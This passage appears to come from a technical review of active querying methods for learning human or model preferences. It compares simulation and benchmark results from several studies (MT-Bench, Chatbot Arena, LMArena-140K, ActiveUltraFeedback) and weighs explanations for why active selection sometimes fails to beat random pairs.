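Roy and colleagues tested active querying on a different task, learning which language model should answer each kind of prompt. Their rule favours closely matched pairs but still gives every pair some chance of being chosen. In simulations, they compared it with uniform random querying and three older active rules. Each method had 100 runs of 1,000 questions, with the first 100 questions in each run chosen at random.

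When both used the same method to fit the answers, their rule generally beat random querying. The older rules, including Double Thompson Sampling and Saha's Maximum-Informative-Pair, sometimes did worse than random querying even when the answers followed the Bradley–Terry formula. A wrong link function therefore can't be the only reason active querying fails.

The researchers then replayed stored comparisons from three public datasets and tested the results on comparisons they had set aside:

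- On MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories, the active learner predicted nearly 80% of preferences after 100 answers. The random learner did little better than guessing.
- On Chatbot Arena, with about 33,000 comparisons collected from the public, active querying again did much better.
- On a newer dataset, LMArena-140K, they kept only the five models with the most comparisons. After 300 answers, neither learner did much better than guessing.

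The random learner's poor result on MT-Bench is surprising because the models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so even a rough overall ranking should predict many of the comparisons. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the researchers fitted or scored the random learner.

The LMArena result is easier to explain. If the models are about equally good within each category, every contest is close and all the questions are about equally informative. The active rule then chooses almost at random.

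### Why the results disagree

A misspecified reward function could explain some of the failures, but few trials test this. Roy and colleagues included a simulation in which no Bradley–Terry rewards fit the win rates, and their rule kept its advantage over random querying. Park and Collins varied the form of the users' rewards and left out features that mattered, but they tested the linear model only with Boundary Lookahead, so we can't tell whether a wrong model hurts active querying more than random querying. Keswani and colleagues made that comparison with simulated moral choices and found that the advantage shrank as the mismatch grew. The trials by Oh, Ji and Asghari and their colleagues did not vary misspecification, and neither did *ActiveUltraFeedback*, so their results can't show whether it was the cause.

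Poor estimates of uncertainty are another possible cause. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's comparisons, choosing the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. The paper calls this method a crude approximation and reports that it made performance worse in some tasks. As noted earlier, Park and Collins also suspect that misleading disagreement between reward functions is why information gain does poorly with many features.

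Oh and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that a modern language model already writes replies varied and relevant enough for random pairs to be informative. Examples from Asghari and colleagues show that this isn't always so. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair among sixteen replies was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral". Their candidates also came from the model being trained, yet active selection helped. They used ensemble disagreement and a separate reward model, whereas Oh and colleagues used large implied margins, so the query rule may explain more of the difference in results than the candidates do.

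The choice of measure is the explanation with the most direct support, because changing it reorders the methods within a single study. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DeltaQwen ranked first by the scores of the DPO models and last by the scores of the reward models. InfoMax did worse than random pairs on the DPO models and about as well on the reward models. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule beat random selection on real people's labels, but it was mainly tested on predicting preferences, so that success may not carry over to online DPO.

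To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run several query rules on the same candidates, with both a restrictive and a flexible reward model, and score the results on more than one measure. They would also need to ask people the chosen questions. Most of the language-model trials used machine labellers or replayed stored answers, so they don't show whether annotators take longer to answer actively chosen questions or find them harder.
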